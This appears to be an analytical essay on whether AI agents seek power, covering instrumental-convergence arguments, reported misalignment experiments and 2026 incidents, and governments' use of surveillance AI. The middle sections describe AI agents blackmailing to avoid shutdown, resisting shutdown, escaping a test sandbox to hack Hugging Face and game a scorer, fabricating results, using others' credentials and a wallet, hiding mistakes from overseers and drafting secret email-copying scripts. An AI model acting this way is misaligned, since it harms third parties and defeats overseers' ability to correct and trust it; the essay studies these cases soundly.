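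- **Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** they would be likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose its power.

Bostrom's definition infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue something from the claim that it would help them achieve a wide range of goals. Thorstad objects that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He does pursue money up to a point, and wants his monthly salary. But he argues that far fewer people pursue money when doing so would greatly harm others, and that most would find world domination rather unappealing even if they could have it.

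The example shows that the gap is real, but how comforting it is depends on whether an AI has anything like Thorstad's scruples. He knows that developers often reward the wrong thing. In one case, an agent that lost points for every dry tomato plant it could see learned to put a bucket over its head. But he thinks language models are much less likely to make such mistakes, because they understand morality and what people mean. He asked GPT-4o whether, if it were superintelligent and its only aim were to cure cancer as quickly as possible, it would give everybody tumours to speed up the research. It answered no and gave sensible moral reasons.

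This is weak evidence. GPT-4o is an old model, and a model loses nothing by refusing a hypothetical crime, so its refusal doesn't reliably predict what it would do with a real opportunity. A better test is to give an agent real access and see what it does.

Thorstad may also be asking Carlsmith to show more than he has to. Carlsmith's fourth premise is only that some misaligned systems will seek power, while Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is about a wide range of agents. A few can be enough to matter, just as banks have vaults because a few people rob them. Thorstad could reply that convergence was supposed to be the reason to expect any dangerous systems at all. If most agents would leave power alone, we need another reason to think a particular one won't. That is fair, but a government would probably run thousands of copies of a single model, and unlike thousands of human clerks, they would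 all have the same scruples or lack of them.

Goal Pursuit by itself is worrying enough for governments. A state has good reason to care about an agent that takes over one ministry's payments, even if nothing worse follows.

### Counting sheep

Thorstad has three objections to using Turner's theorems in this argument. The first is that the theorems support the wrong claim. At most they show that agents will tend to avoid shutdown, which would help explain why people couldn't stop an AI already trying to disempower them, but not why it would try to in the first place. In the theorems, having power just means being well placed to achieve one's goals, which might be to benefit humanity, drink green tea or save the whales.

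This is a serious gap in an argument about the end of human control. It matters less to a ministry, which needs to be able to switch its agent off even if the agent's goal is benign.

He then imagines replacing the single shutdown state with a large network of states called Dreamland. The agent can move freely between these states but can never leave, and it does only harmless things there, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of every future available outside. The theorem then implies that going there is optimal at least as often as staying out. If Turner and colleagues accept this, there is an easy solution to the threat: teach AI agents about Dreamland. If they reply that a clever agent would see little difference between one period of counting sheep and another, they give up the counting method that made shutdown look unattractive.

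The toy case has the same problem. Suppose we split shutdown into ten outcomes that differ only in how many sheep the agent has counted. There are now 13 outcomes, and if we draw their values as before, the best one is a shutdown outcome ten times in 13. The odds have changed only because we listed shutdown in more detail. Defenders of the theorem can reply that staying on really does give an agent access to more of what agents care about. This is probably true for most goals that people would give an agent, but it is an assumption about those goals, and the theorem was supposed to work without one.

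Thorstad's remaining objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, not on shuffled versions of them. In his example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but it isn't luck that he isn't one, because he didn't acquire his values at random when he was brought up. Adding blackmail and murder to his options would greatly increase the number of shufflings that make him a criminal, but it wouldn't make him more dangerous. Developers likewise train a system towards some values and away from others, however imperfectly, so its values aren't random either.

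This is the most serious objection, because the theorem doesn't account for training. However, ministries don't choose goals at random either. They choose goals like collecting more tax or stopping more fraud, and extra data, access and time nearly always help with those. Even without the theorem, power would clearly be useful to such an agent. Whether it seeks power depends on the other values it got from training, which is Thorstad's point about the bank.

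The philosopher Dmitri Gallow has related doubts. According to Thorstad, Gallow agrees that superintelligent agents may tend to keep their options open, but argues that disempowering humans might close options, because it would leave fewer agents to deal with. An agent that prefers to keep an option open also needn't want to make it as secure as possible. Gallow concludes that we can't show AI agents will seek power in any troubling sense without assuming more about what they are like and what they want.

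He also warns that some definitions of "power" make the thesis true but uninteresting. If power means the ability to pursue your ends effectively and without giving anything up, it is obviously useful to have.

### What survives

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney responds to Gallow and to an earlier paper by Thorstad. He agrees that the existing theorems assume too much, but he thinks the thesis contains "a non-trivial grain of truth".

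Tarsney replaces the board game with a decision tree, in which the agent's choices and chance events lead to a final outcome. Each plan gives the agent a lottery, meaning a set of probabilities for the outcomes. Roughly, an agent has more power when it can choose from a wider range of lotteries. He then imagines a "random agent" that maximises expected utility perfectly. We know nothing about its goals except that it is not indifferent between all outcomes.

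Suppose this agent must choose between two positions, one of which gives it more power. Power is weakly convergent if the agent is at least as likely to choose the more powerful position as the other. It is strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to choose the more powerful position, and absolutely convergent if the agent is certain or almost certain to. Tarsney finds that whether power is convergent, and in which sense, depends on what counts as a wider range.

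| What makes the first position more powerful than the second | Strongest convergence Tarsney proves |
|---|---|
| It offers every lottery that the second offers, and more | Strict |
| It extends the second's range of lotteries in every direction | Absolute |
| It offers a relabelled copy of the second's lotteries, and more | Weak |
| It extends a relabelled copy of the second's range in every direction | Strict |

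Survival fits the first row fairly well. An agent that no longer exists can do nothing, so it has only one lottery available. If it survives, it can usually get that same lottery by doing nothing, and it can also do other things. This argument doesn't depend on counting states, so adding more sheep doesn't affect it.

The argument assumes that being off is equivalent to staying on and doing nothing. That is roughly true for a chess robot. But if a minister orders an agent to shut down and it stays on, it has disobeyed even if it does nothing else, and an agent that cared about obeying would not treat the two as equal. Tarsney himself notes that an agent with a strong enough aversion to seeking power might turn it down whatever the benefits. But he thinks that if we know nothing about an agent's preferences, we have no more reason to expect an aversion to power than an attraction to it.

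Tarsney also proves that we cannot always rank an agent's options by power without knowing more about its goals. For example, suppose there are four candidates to run the central bank. In one position, the agent can remove one candidate, and a fair draw then decides between the other three. In the other position, the agent can back one candidate, who then has a one in two chance of winning, while each of the others has a one in six chance.

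An agent that would be happy with three of the candidates and dreads the fourth should prefer the veto, because the fourth would still win one time in six if the agent backed a favourite instead. An agent that likes only one candidate should prefer to back that candidate, because this gives it a one in two chance of success, compared with one in three using the veto. Neither position is simply more powerful. Real choices usually involve trade-offs like this, and in those cases instrumental convergence may predict nothing.

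Convergence is more informative when an agent can get absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, because such power serves every goal. Nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. Tarsney concludes that an agent with a good chance of getting it will be tempted to try, for most goals, unless the agent already expects to do very well or the attempt would set back its goal too much. Convergence may not be very informative if the agent has many rivals, no hope of anything like absolute power, and serious risks in trying. This agrees with Bostrom's exception for agents that face rivals.

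Seeking power doesn't always mean taking it from others. Tarsney describes friends ordering a pizza who are all so meek that they would accept any topping one of them suggested. Each of them has absolute power over the pizza. But when people want different things and won't give way, as in most politics, one person's power at least partly reduces another's.

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) also make only a conditional claim. They say that resources, continued operation and freedom of action could become useful to an AI system, depending on the system and its constraints.

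### An agent inside the state

Tarsney does not discuss governments, so what follows is an inference from his result. An AI agent in an ordinary democratic ministry seems at first to be the case where instrumental convergence predicts little. Courts can overrule it, auditors can read its records, and other departments guard their own budgets. If it tried to take over the treasury, somebody would probably quickly revoke its access.

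However, the power that matters to an agent is power over the outcomes it cares about. An agent that cares only about its money-laundering score needs control over just the bank transfers, the records from which the ministry calculates the score, and the few officials who could change the scoring rule or switch the agent off. The ministry might routinely give it control over the transfers and records. If it could then get round the officials, it would have nearly absolute power over everything it values. It could therefore be in Tarsney's tempting case even with no chance of ruling anyone else.

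The agent might ignore the transfers altogether. Omohundro pointed out that a chess robot whose goal is to raise the number in its register of wins can simply change the number. An agent with access to the ministry's records could change its figures in the same way. The minister would see excellent figures while the laundering continued. But the agent would still have a reason to stop anyone from correcting the records.

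The form of government also matters. A ruler who closes the independent courts and audit office, and then runs tax, police and payments through one AI system, removes the rivals that would make it risky for the AI to try to seize power. On this reasoning, a dictatorship that wanted an especially obedient AI would give it unusually good reasons to disobey. A federal state with a dozen incompatible databases would be safer, although not by design.

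Tarsney's exceptions also suggest that a cautious government might give an agent tasks that have an end and that it can do nearly as well as possible by following the rules, because it would then gain little from extra power. For example, "Clear these 4,000 applications by Friday" is a safer instruction than "reduce the backlog". Somebody outside the agent's reach should also keep the records and control the off switch, so that it would be difficult and risky for the agent to go after them.

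All this assumes an agent that maximises consistently and whose goals are unknown. The agents that governments can buy have had training meant to make them defer to officials. If that training works, an agent would not seek power even if power could be useful to it, just as Thorstad leaves the bank alone.

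## Have AI systems acted on aims nobody gave them?

Experiments on 2025 models and a long run of incidents in 2026 give some idea of how well training makes AI agents defer to people when they have real access and something is in their way. In nearly all of these cases, an agent did things nobody wanted. But an agent can do a lot of damage while pursuing a goal somebody gave it, so this alone doesn't show that it had an aim of its own.

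### What would count as an agent's own goal

If an agent had a goal that nobody gave it, we should expect three things:

1. The goal persists across tasks. An agent that wants to stay in operation should want this whether it is sorting visa applications or checking tax returns.
2. It appears when the task gives no reason for it. An agent that asks for more computing power during a huge calculation probably just wants to finish the calculation. It would be odder if the agent asked while translating a letter.
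3. It survives attempts to correct it. If the behaviour stops as soon as somebody clearly forbids it, the agent may have misunderstood, or it may care more about obeying.

For anyone who has to control an agent, the most important thing about its aims is whether they persist after it is corrected. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, describes walking his dog, who puts something foul in his mouth and drops it when asked. The dog had an aim of his own, but it didn't threaten Thorstad's authority because the dog gave it up when corrected.

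These three tests help to distinguish an agent pursuing an aim nobody gave it from one doing its assigned job badly or too eagerly. They are not conclusive, because a persistent software fault could meet them all, and an agent that hid its goal well would not seem to meet any.

### Blackmail and shutdown

In the best-known experiment, Anthropic gave its model Claude 4 access to fictional emails from which it could infer that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down at five o'clock. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

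Anthropic reported on a wider set of such experiments in "Agentic Misalignment" in June 2025. Models from every major provider that Anthropic tested showed at least some willingness to blackmail people, spy on a company or, in extreme scenarios, take actions that could lead to a death. Anthropic attributed this to "deliberate strategic reasoning", not confusion, and said it knew of no such case in real use. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reproduces parts of the report.

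The experiments show that models can choose serious harm when it gets them past an obstacle. They are weaker evidence that models have aims nobody gave them, because the experimenters supplied the threat, the deadline and the secret. A single scenario can't show whether a model would protect itself during other work. Anthropic noted that its blackmail scenario involved an imminent event, and that one could imagine models acting against people who might become a threat later. That behavior would be stronger evidence of an aim nobody gave, because the model would have to find the threat on its own.

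Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research tested resistance to shutdown more directly. As Thorstad describes it, they gave thirteen models a list of maths problems. Partway through, each model learned that asking for the next problem would shut it down. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, avoided the shutdown and carried on with the maths between 88% and 95% of the time.

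The models had been told to finish the maths but not that shutdown mattered more, so the researchers added an instruction to comply with shutdown requests. This cut resistance to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but Grok 4 still resisted 72% of the time. When told to comply even if this interfered with the task, Grok 4 resisted 67% of the time. Its resistance fell to 2% only when it was told that shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction".

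Researchers at Google DeepMind then made the instructions clearer still by telling three leading models exactly how to let the shutdown happen, and the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when the researchers explained that the models would be wiped and replaced by a more capable system.

This last result is hard to explain if the models wanted to survive, since a model that did should resist more when told this. More likely, they had two conflicting instructions and followed the one about maths. Thorstad adds that this was one study of one task, in which continuing did no significant harm, and that under explicit instructions the problem lay largely with one model. He reasonably concludes that the results give little support to fears of an existential catastrophe. But a ministry also has to worry about smaller failures, and it would not want an agent that ignores two out of three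 plain orders to stop, even if the agent's only motive is to finish the maths problems.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has published a broader criticism of this sort of research. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare research on "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. They say the ape researchers attributed too many human traits to their animals, relied too much on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory of what they were looking for. They ask researchers who study scheming to avoid these mistakes.

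Their criticism applies well to the blackmail story, which became famous because it is a good story, but less well to the shutdown tests, which varied one instruction at a time and counted the results. Varying the instructions showed that a will to survive was a poor explanation.

All of these experiments used models from 2025. In 2026 the evidence began to come from incidents that nobody had staged.

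### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could break into software. The test gives each agent a program with a known flaw, which the agent must use to obtain a hidden piece of text, the flag. The instructions prohibited any other method and said that agents using one would fail. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to see the models' full abilities, but it meant to keep the agents isolated from the internet and from one another.

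The agents found a way to exchange messages and then to get onto the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company detected suspicious activity on 19 July and linked it to the break-in the next day.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest account of the agents' behaviour. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' chains of thought, the working notes a model writes before it acts. They found that about 1,200 agents had sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about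 700 of the agents joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is sold to the public.

The agents mostly gave passing the test as a reason for joining. The investigators had an AI model label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and an agent could have several.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents, out of 100 |
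|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

For about 60 of the agents, understanding the scorer was the main reason. OpenAI's own report puts more weight on the search for solutions, but in both accounts the agents were trying to get a passing mark.

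The attack was also unnecessary. Within hours of setting up their message board, the agents had worked out what the flags were and could have submitted them for full marks. They held them back because they had read the paper about ExploitGym and believed that a scorer would check their transcripts for cheating. They broke into another company to learn how to get past this check, which OpenAI was not using.

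The instructions ruled out every method except one, so Yann LeCun's defence that the agents were doing exactly what OpenAI had asked doesn't fit. The transcripts also show that agents often recognised that they were out of bounds. One wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Ignorance therefore doesn't explain their behaviour, although Fortune (2026) suggested in July that the models may not have thought of their work as cheating, and quoted a Hugging Face employee who said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

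A few agents held back. One called the activity malicious and stayed out of it. When another proposed emailing a researcher to ask for access to a dataset, a third vetoed the idea because it would mean manipulating a real person. But over 90% of the agents active on the board at the height of the attack joined in. The investigators found at most six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them did so.

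OpenAI gives several reasons why an agent would go to such lengths to pass a test. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The longer an agent could work, the more likely it was to end up there. Training had also rewarded earlier cheating. One agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing it, but it found the original, copied it and received a reward.

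In another training task, an agent had to publish a post on a test website with a particular timestamp. The website had no way to set the time, so the agent took full control of the computer it was using and changed the time from there. It too received a reward. This is a very small example of instrumental convergence, because the agent gained control of a whole machine to set a timestamp, with no apparent desire for power itself.

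So the agents may have had an aim that nobody meant to give them. OpenAI wanted them to solve problems, but its training rewarded them for appearing to have solved them, and some evidently learned to pursue that instead. This aim persists across tasks, and OpenAI found that cheating increased during the training that led to the research model. But every task comes with a score, which gives the agents a reason to pursue this aim.

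The behavior also seems to respond to correction. After the attack, OpenAI tested how often its models would compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. It found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with the software and standing instructions its customers get. The figure is preliminary, and OpenAI has an obvious interest in reporting a large drop. If the figure is right, what happened in July depended heavily on how OpenAI had set up the test.

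### Agents that helped one another

The cheating is fairly easy to explain. It is harder to explain why agents gave up their own chances of passing to help others.

Wijk and colleagues describe agents that volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own runs, so that other agents could learn about the scorer. Other agents recruited the volunteers and sometimes pressured them. One coordinator told a volunteer to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath", and the volunteer did. Another volunteer hesitated because it had a very large budget left, then agreed.

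This is some evidence against the view that these systems have a strong drive to survive. Most of the volunteers in the reported cases believed they had already spoiled their chances, so they may have thought they had little to lose. But some agents that had not spoiled their chances still spent time on other agents' problems, and one noted that the task included no instruction to help.

Helping other agents fits the criteria for an agent's own goal fairly well. It had appeared in other tasks. In a training run in May, for example, an agent that needed a protein database left a note asking any other agent that had the file to upload it. The helping often went beyond what the task gave the agent a reason to do. It also resumed after OpenAI wiped the agents' first message board in early July when it replaced the server. The agents were leaving messages in a new place within a day of the tests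 restarting.

However, OpenAI had corrected the server, not the model, so this is weak evidence about whether retraining would work. OpenAI's explanation is plausible. It trains models to work in teams through an official messaging tool, and it thinks the habit spread to situations where the tool was absent. Training then reinforced the habit in some of those cases. Nobody intended this, but a habit of teamwork falls well short of a plan. Also, most of the help, like everything else on the board, served to cheat the scorer.

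The investigators acknowledge several weaknesses in their findings. They had far too much material to read themselves, so they spent about $400,000 of computing credits on having it read by GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack. They found that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it lied to them. They did not have time to check the table of motives carefully. OpenAI chose the dates they looked at and could remove non-public information from their report, although they say they disclosed any removal that was important to their conclusions. They did not study how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse.

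Chains of thought may soon become less useful for inferring a model's motives. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's evaluations of its newer model, Astra, found a substantial decline in how much the chain of thought reveals about potential misbehaviour.

### What OpenAI disclosed afterwards

Hugging Face was not the only case. On 4 September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported finding roughly 17,000 posts on a German software wiki, which had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged the next day that its agents had written to outside websites and that it had not disclosed this. The company promised a framework for reporting such behaviour and published its first six cases less than two weeks later.

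Four of the six incidents described in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) involved cheating, fabrication or unauthorised communication. One agent could not find earnings figures for a Californian county, so it used exposed credentials without permission. It still failed to find the figures and made them up. Another had solved a problem itself but had been told to cite a web page, so it uploaded a file and cited that.

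By mid-October the list had grown to 19. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, describes an agent that downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website after the site had refused it access. The agent questioned several times whether this was ethical, but went ahead. A separate AI grader marked some of its answers correct. In another case, a model related to GPT-5.6 Sol found someone's cryptocurrency wallet and asked itself whether it had permission to use it. It decided that the money was "effectively abandoned" and used it to pay for something its task required.

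These agents acted beyond what anybody had authorised, but each was trying to finish a job. They seem to have argued themselves out of their doubts by finding a reason to continue. This could be just as bad for the wallet's owner as if the agent had wanted the money for itself. Better instructions, tighter access and graders that detect theft ought to reduce such behaviour, but they might not weaken an aim unrelated to the task.

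Two other disclosures look more like evidence of an independent aim. In one, an unreleased version of Astra left notes on 27 occasions during training, telling itself to ignore its normal constraints in future work and not to be subservient to people. One note read, in part, "You do not answer to corporations or governments". Forlini reports that an OpenAI researcher called the behavior relatively infrequent but a cause for concern.

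The notes do better on the tests than the theft of the hospital data. Nothing in the published description suggests that a task required them, and the model addressed them to its future self, which looks like an attempt to make an attitude persist. But the description doesn't say that the model's later work became less obedient. The wording also resembles the prompts that people post online to make chatbots drop their rules. The model was probably trained on hundreds of those, so it may have been reproducing a familiar kind of text. We would need to know whether the notes changed what the model did, and whether it kept writing them after OpenAI had trained it not to.

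GPT-5.6 Sol also left notes for itself during training, many of them about hiding mistakes from the person overseeing it. One was an instruction to be "transparent only if asked". Hiding mistakes makes sense as a way to get better marks, and an employee afraid of a bad review might do the same.

OpenAI disclosed the other candidate later, on 18 November. One of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to a recipient who had no right to see it. The agent never ran the scripts or sent any email, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. OpenAI said it was uncertain of the cause, but that the behaviour might have come from training models to resist prompt injections, which are hostile instructions hidden in the material a model reads. Secretly copying email is what a spy would do, and no ordinary task would call for it. But this is one case, the agent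 did not go through with it, and a model trained on many examples of an attack might simply produce one.

### Told never to give up

In October 2026 the research company Trajectory Labs deliberately set agents an impossible task. It told them to obtain the official answers to nonexistent problems, supposedly from a mathematics test owned by the research organisation Epoch AI. It also told them repeatedly never to stop or give up. About 40 agents started probing Epoch AI's real website for administrators' credentials and private records. Some posed as staff. When the researchers moved the experiment to a copy of the site, some agents recognised the copy and went back to the original.

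The agents sent 487 messages in three hours to a hotline that Epoch AI had set up so they could write to its staff. This account comes from andreyex.ru's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a second-hand report in Russian. Trajectory Labs said the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI could not confirm this.

If the account is accurate, OpenAI's models are not the only ones that behave this way. The behavior is weak evidence of independent aims, because the agents had been told never to give up. Going back to the real site looks like resistance to correction, but the agents were also obeying that instruction.

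Something similar has happened outside testing. The OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) records that GPT-5.6 Sol deleted customers' files and whole databases without their consent. The entry attributes this to how the model interpreted instructions and permissions, though an AI system wrote that explanation. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes another model, which some of the company's staff were using for long tasks, and says that its persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. OpenAI paused access when it saw failures that its earlier tests had missed, and restored limited access after adding monitoring and further training.

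Counts of incidents differ by source. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had documented 44 cases of agents from major developers acting against users' intentions, escaping test environments or faking results. On 16 November California sued OpenAI, alleging that the company had internally acknowledged at least 80 cases of agents acting out of bounds. OpenAI rejects the allegations as the state presents them, according to volny.centrum.cz's *AI se znovu vymkla kontrole a pronikla do cizích systémů*. OpenAI alone has reviewed millions of runs, but nobody has published how many times agents did as they were told, so these totals can't be used to calculate how often agents misbehave.

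### Zeal, trespass and independent aims

The cases fall into three groups, although the first two overlap. In the shutdown tests and the deletion of customers' files, the agents seem to have been too zealous or careless about an assigned task. In the Hugging Face, hospital data and wallet cases, the agents were so zealous that they did things nobody had authorised. Only a few cases offer any evidence that an agent had an aim of its own.

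| Behaviour | Persists across tasks? | Appears without a reason in the task? | Survives correction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail to avoid shutdown | Not shown | Doubtful: the scenario supplied a threat | Not shown |
| Resisting shutdown during maths | Not shown | No: it let the model finish | Rarely, once instructions were clear |
| Cheating to pass a test | Yes | No: every task had a score | Much rarer in OpenAI's customer setup |
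| Helping other agents | Yes | Often | Came back after a server wipe; retraining unknown |
| Notes rejecting subservience | Unclear: 27 cases in training | Apparently | Unknown |
| Scripts to copy email | One known case | Apparently | Unknown |

No row has a clear yes in all three columns. This evidence does not refute the claim that AI has no intrinsic drive for power. No agent here was shown to value control for its own sake, and some of the agents at Hugging Face gave up their runs when others asked.

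The claim that AI does not seek power of its own is much harder to defend. About 700 agents gained control over parts of a company's systems, although nobody had asked them to and their instructions ruled it out. That counts as power-seeking whatever their motive. The AI researcher Stuart Russell told a conference in November that "significant loss of control events" were already happening and could easily happen in financial markets, the Hindustan Times reports.

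### From the laboratory to the ministry

Nearly all these agents belonged to developers or testers, and some ran without the safeguards that customers get. Applying the findings to a government's systems is therefore an inference, and in some ways it probably overstates the danger. A ministry would normally buy the finished product, with its standing instructions and filters, and wouldn't ask its agents to break into software. OpenAI says that a second model, which it offers customers for reviewing risky actions, would have flagged most of the dangerous ones at Hugging Face.

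But governments could easily recreate the conditions that led to the attack. The trouble at OpenAI began in May with an accidentally impossible task, which required an agent to use documents it couldn't open. Public administration has many tasks like that. An official might tell an agent to complete 4,000 benefit claims by Friday when the proof of income for half of them is in another department's database. An honest agent would report that it can't finish. An agent that had learned in training to get the result by any means might make up the incomes or look for a way into the other department's database. If the minister's dashboard showed only the number of completed claims, either of these would look like excellent work.

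A ministry might also take a long time to find out. Most of the 19 incidents OpenAI had disclosed by October took place in May or June, and it discovered or disclosed them only months later. OpenAI didn't notice the 26 June payment from the cryptocurrency wallet until September, even though it had built the model and kept a record of its reasoning.

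## How have governments used AI to extend their power?

The best-studied systems that governments have used to control people match faces or score people. They don't make plans, and they are much simpler than the agents that attacked Hugging Face. This makes them a good source of evidence for the view that the danger comes from whoever gives the orders. For each one, we can ask who gave the order, what the system did, what people still decided and what changed as a result.

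### Police purchases in China

In August 2018 a city police department in Heilongjiang Province signed a contract for a facial-recognition system that had to cover at least 30 million people. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) use thousands of contracts like this one to ask whether Chinese police buy the technology in response to unrest, and whether unrest falls afterwards.

They searched nearly three million contracts that Chinese authorities at all levels signed between 2013 and 2019 for those with any of 7,837 firms that make facial-recognition AI. They found 28,023 that involved the police or other public security bodies. To measure unrest, they used GDELT, a database of events extracted automatically from news reports, and found 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020. They then compared prefectures, which are administrative areas below provinces,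 quarter by quarter.

Public security bodies bought more facial-recognition AI after unrest in their prefecture. Roughly 18 more events in one quarter went with 0.7 more contracts in the next, compared with an average of 1.7 (unrest one standard deviation higher went with purchases about 0.2 standard deviations higher). Purchases were only slightly higher before the unrest, and the effect faded after a quarter, so the police seem to have been reacting to events.

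Unrest and purchases might still have had a common cause, such as a fast-growing local economy, so the economists looked at unrest that depended on the weather. A storm can keep people at home, but it can also cause the hardship they protest about. On days with unrest elsewhere in China, a prefecture's weather helped to predict whether it would have unrest too. Weather presumably doesn't affect police purchases of software directly, so if purchases rise after weather-related unrest, the unrest is probably the reason. Purchases did rise, and the estimated effect was larger than before, at between 0.35 and 0.38 standard deviations.

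The police also bought more high-resolution cameras after unrest. A year after buying AI, police departments were hiring fewer people, and more of their recruits had desk jobs. These hiring changes matter for whether a ruler could eventually manage with far fewer human supporters.

### The effect on later protest

It is harder to find out whether the technology worked. Counting protests after each purchase would be misleading, because the places that buy most are the ones that already have trouble, just as a town with many fire engines may have many fires. Beraja and colleagues instead asked whether weather that favours unrest leads to less of it where the police already own more AI. In simplified form, their model is:

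Unrest = β₁ × AI stock + β₂ × weather + β₃ × (weather × AI stock) + controls

"Weather" means the amount of unrest that the weather predicts, and "AI stock" means the AI that public security bodies had bought up to the previous quarter. The important number is β₃, which is negative if the same weather produces less unrest in places with more AI.

The estimate for β₂ is about 0.92 and for β₃ about −0.23. In a prefecture with an average stock of AI, one extra standard deviation of unrest-friendly weather adds about 0.92 standard deviations of unrest. In a prefecture with one standard deviation more AI, it adds about 0.69, a quarter less. Where the police had bought both AI and cameras, the reduction was at least half, but cameras alone made no detectable difference.

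Police forces that buy a lot of AI may also be better organised or more repressive in other ways, so the economists tested whether such differences could explain the result. AI bought by banks, hospitals and schools did not significantly weaken the effect of the weather, so the result isn't just a sign of modern local government. Nor did a history of unrest or local leaders with strong hopes of promotion significantly weaken it. Allowing for the number of police hired hardly changed the estimate.

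These checks make the result fairly convincing, but it is not very precise. The estimated reduction is a quarter, with a margin of error from almost nothing to about a half. Police forces' stock of AI also wasn't random, so some other difference between them could explain part of the reduction. Censorship could distort the counts, which come from news reports. However, the economists cite research suggesting that Chinese censors generally allow reports of local unrest, and they found similar patterns for protests, demands and threats.

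The contracts also can't show what the police did with the software. They may have found and arrested organisers, or people may have stayed at home because they expected the cameras to recognise them. In either case, local officials chose to buy the system, and other officials presumably chose whom to question. This fits very well with the claim that the risk comes through political actors. The economists don't think AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

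The purchases also improved the technology. Two years after a firm won its first security contract in a prefecture with recent unrest, it had produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of nearly half. Many were for commercial customers. Such a contract tripled the likelihood that the firm would start exporting.

### Selling surveillance abroad

In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, the same economists (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) looked at who buys these exports. They collected 1,636 international deals for surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021, starting from a list of sources by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, and then searching company websites and news reports for more. China was the largest exporter, with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215.

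They divided the importing countries into mature democracies and the rest, using a standard index of political regimes. The averages per country are not what one might expect:

| Surveillance AI deals per importing country | Mature democracies | Weak democracies and autocracies |
|---|---|---|
| From all exporters | 18.2 | 8.5 |
| From China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| From the United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |

Mature democracies made more than twice as many deals, so dictatorships are not the only buyers of surveillance AI. Richer countries buy more of most advanced technology, so Beraja and colleagues compared purchases of surveillance AI with purchases of other advanced technology, such as robots and genomic products. By this comparison, autocracies and weak democracies buy an unusually large amount of surveillance AI, especially from China. China's exports of other advanced technology don't skew toward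 these countries, and neither do American exports of surveillance AI.

Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to import Chinese surveillance AI in years when they had unrest at home, and their imports coincided with a decline in the quality of their political institutions. Mature democracies were no more likely to import it in years of unrest, and the economists detected no erosion of their electoral institutions during or after the imports.

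This does not show that the cameras caused the decline. A president frightened by protests might order cameras and close newspapers in the same month, and would have closed the newspapers even without the cameras. The data also come largely from companies' announcements, which record sales, not use. American firms may not announce sales to unpleasant governments, although the results were very similar when the economists excluded the United States.

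Carter and Carter (2025), in *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship*, come closer to measuring how governments use the technology they buy. They studied transfers from Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, which included more than AI. They asked whether recipients then did more digital surveillance, shut down or filtered the internet more often, or punished more people for what they wrote online. They compared each recipient with a weighted combination of countries that resembled it before the transfer. They found that Huawei's technology increased digital repression in autocracies, but they found no overall effect in democracies, which are more likely to have digital privacy laws.

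That overall finding has exceptions. Stanford CDDRL's research summary, *Huawei and Global Authoritarianism*, points to India, a world leader in shutting down the internet. Democracies whose elected leaders have weakened institutions and civil society seem more likely to impose shutdowns or monitor media. But even these are unlikely to use Huawei's technology to block websites or arrest people for what they do online. Regular elections evidently don't prevent every kind of digital repression, though they may help prevent the worst kinds.

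### Does the technology itself matter?

Carter and Carter found, roughly, that the same equipment leads to repression in one country and not in another, which shows that politics matters. But the equipment can matter too, just as crops need rain as well as good soil. These studies therefore don't show that politics explains everything or that the equipment is neutral.

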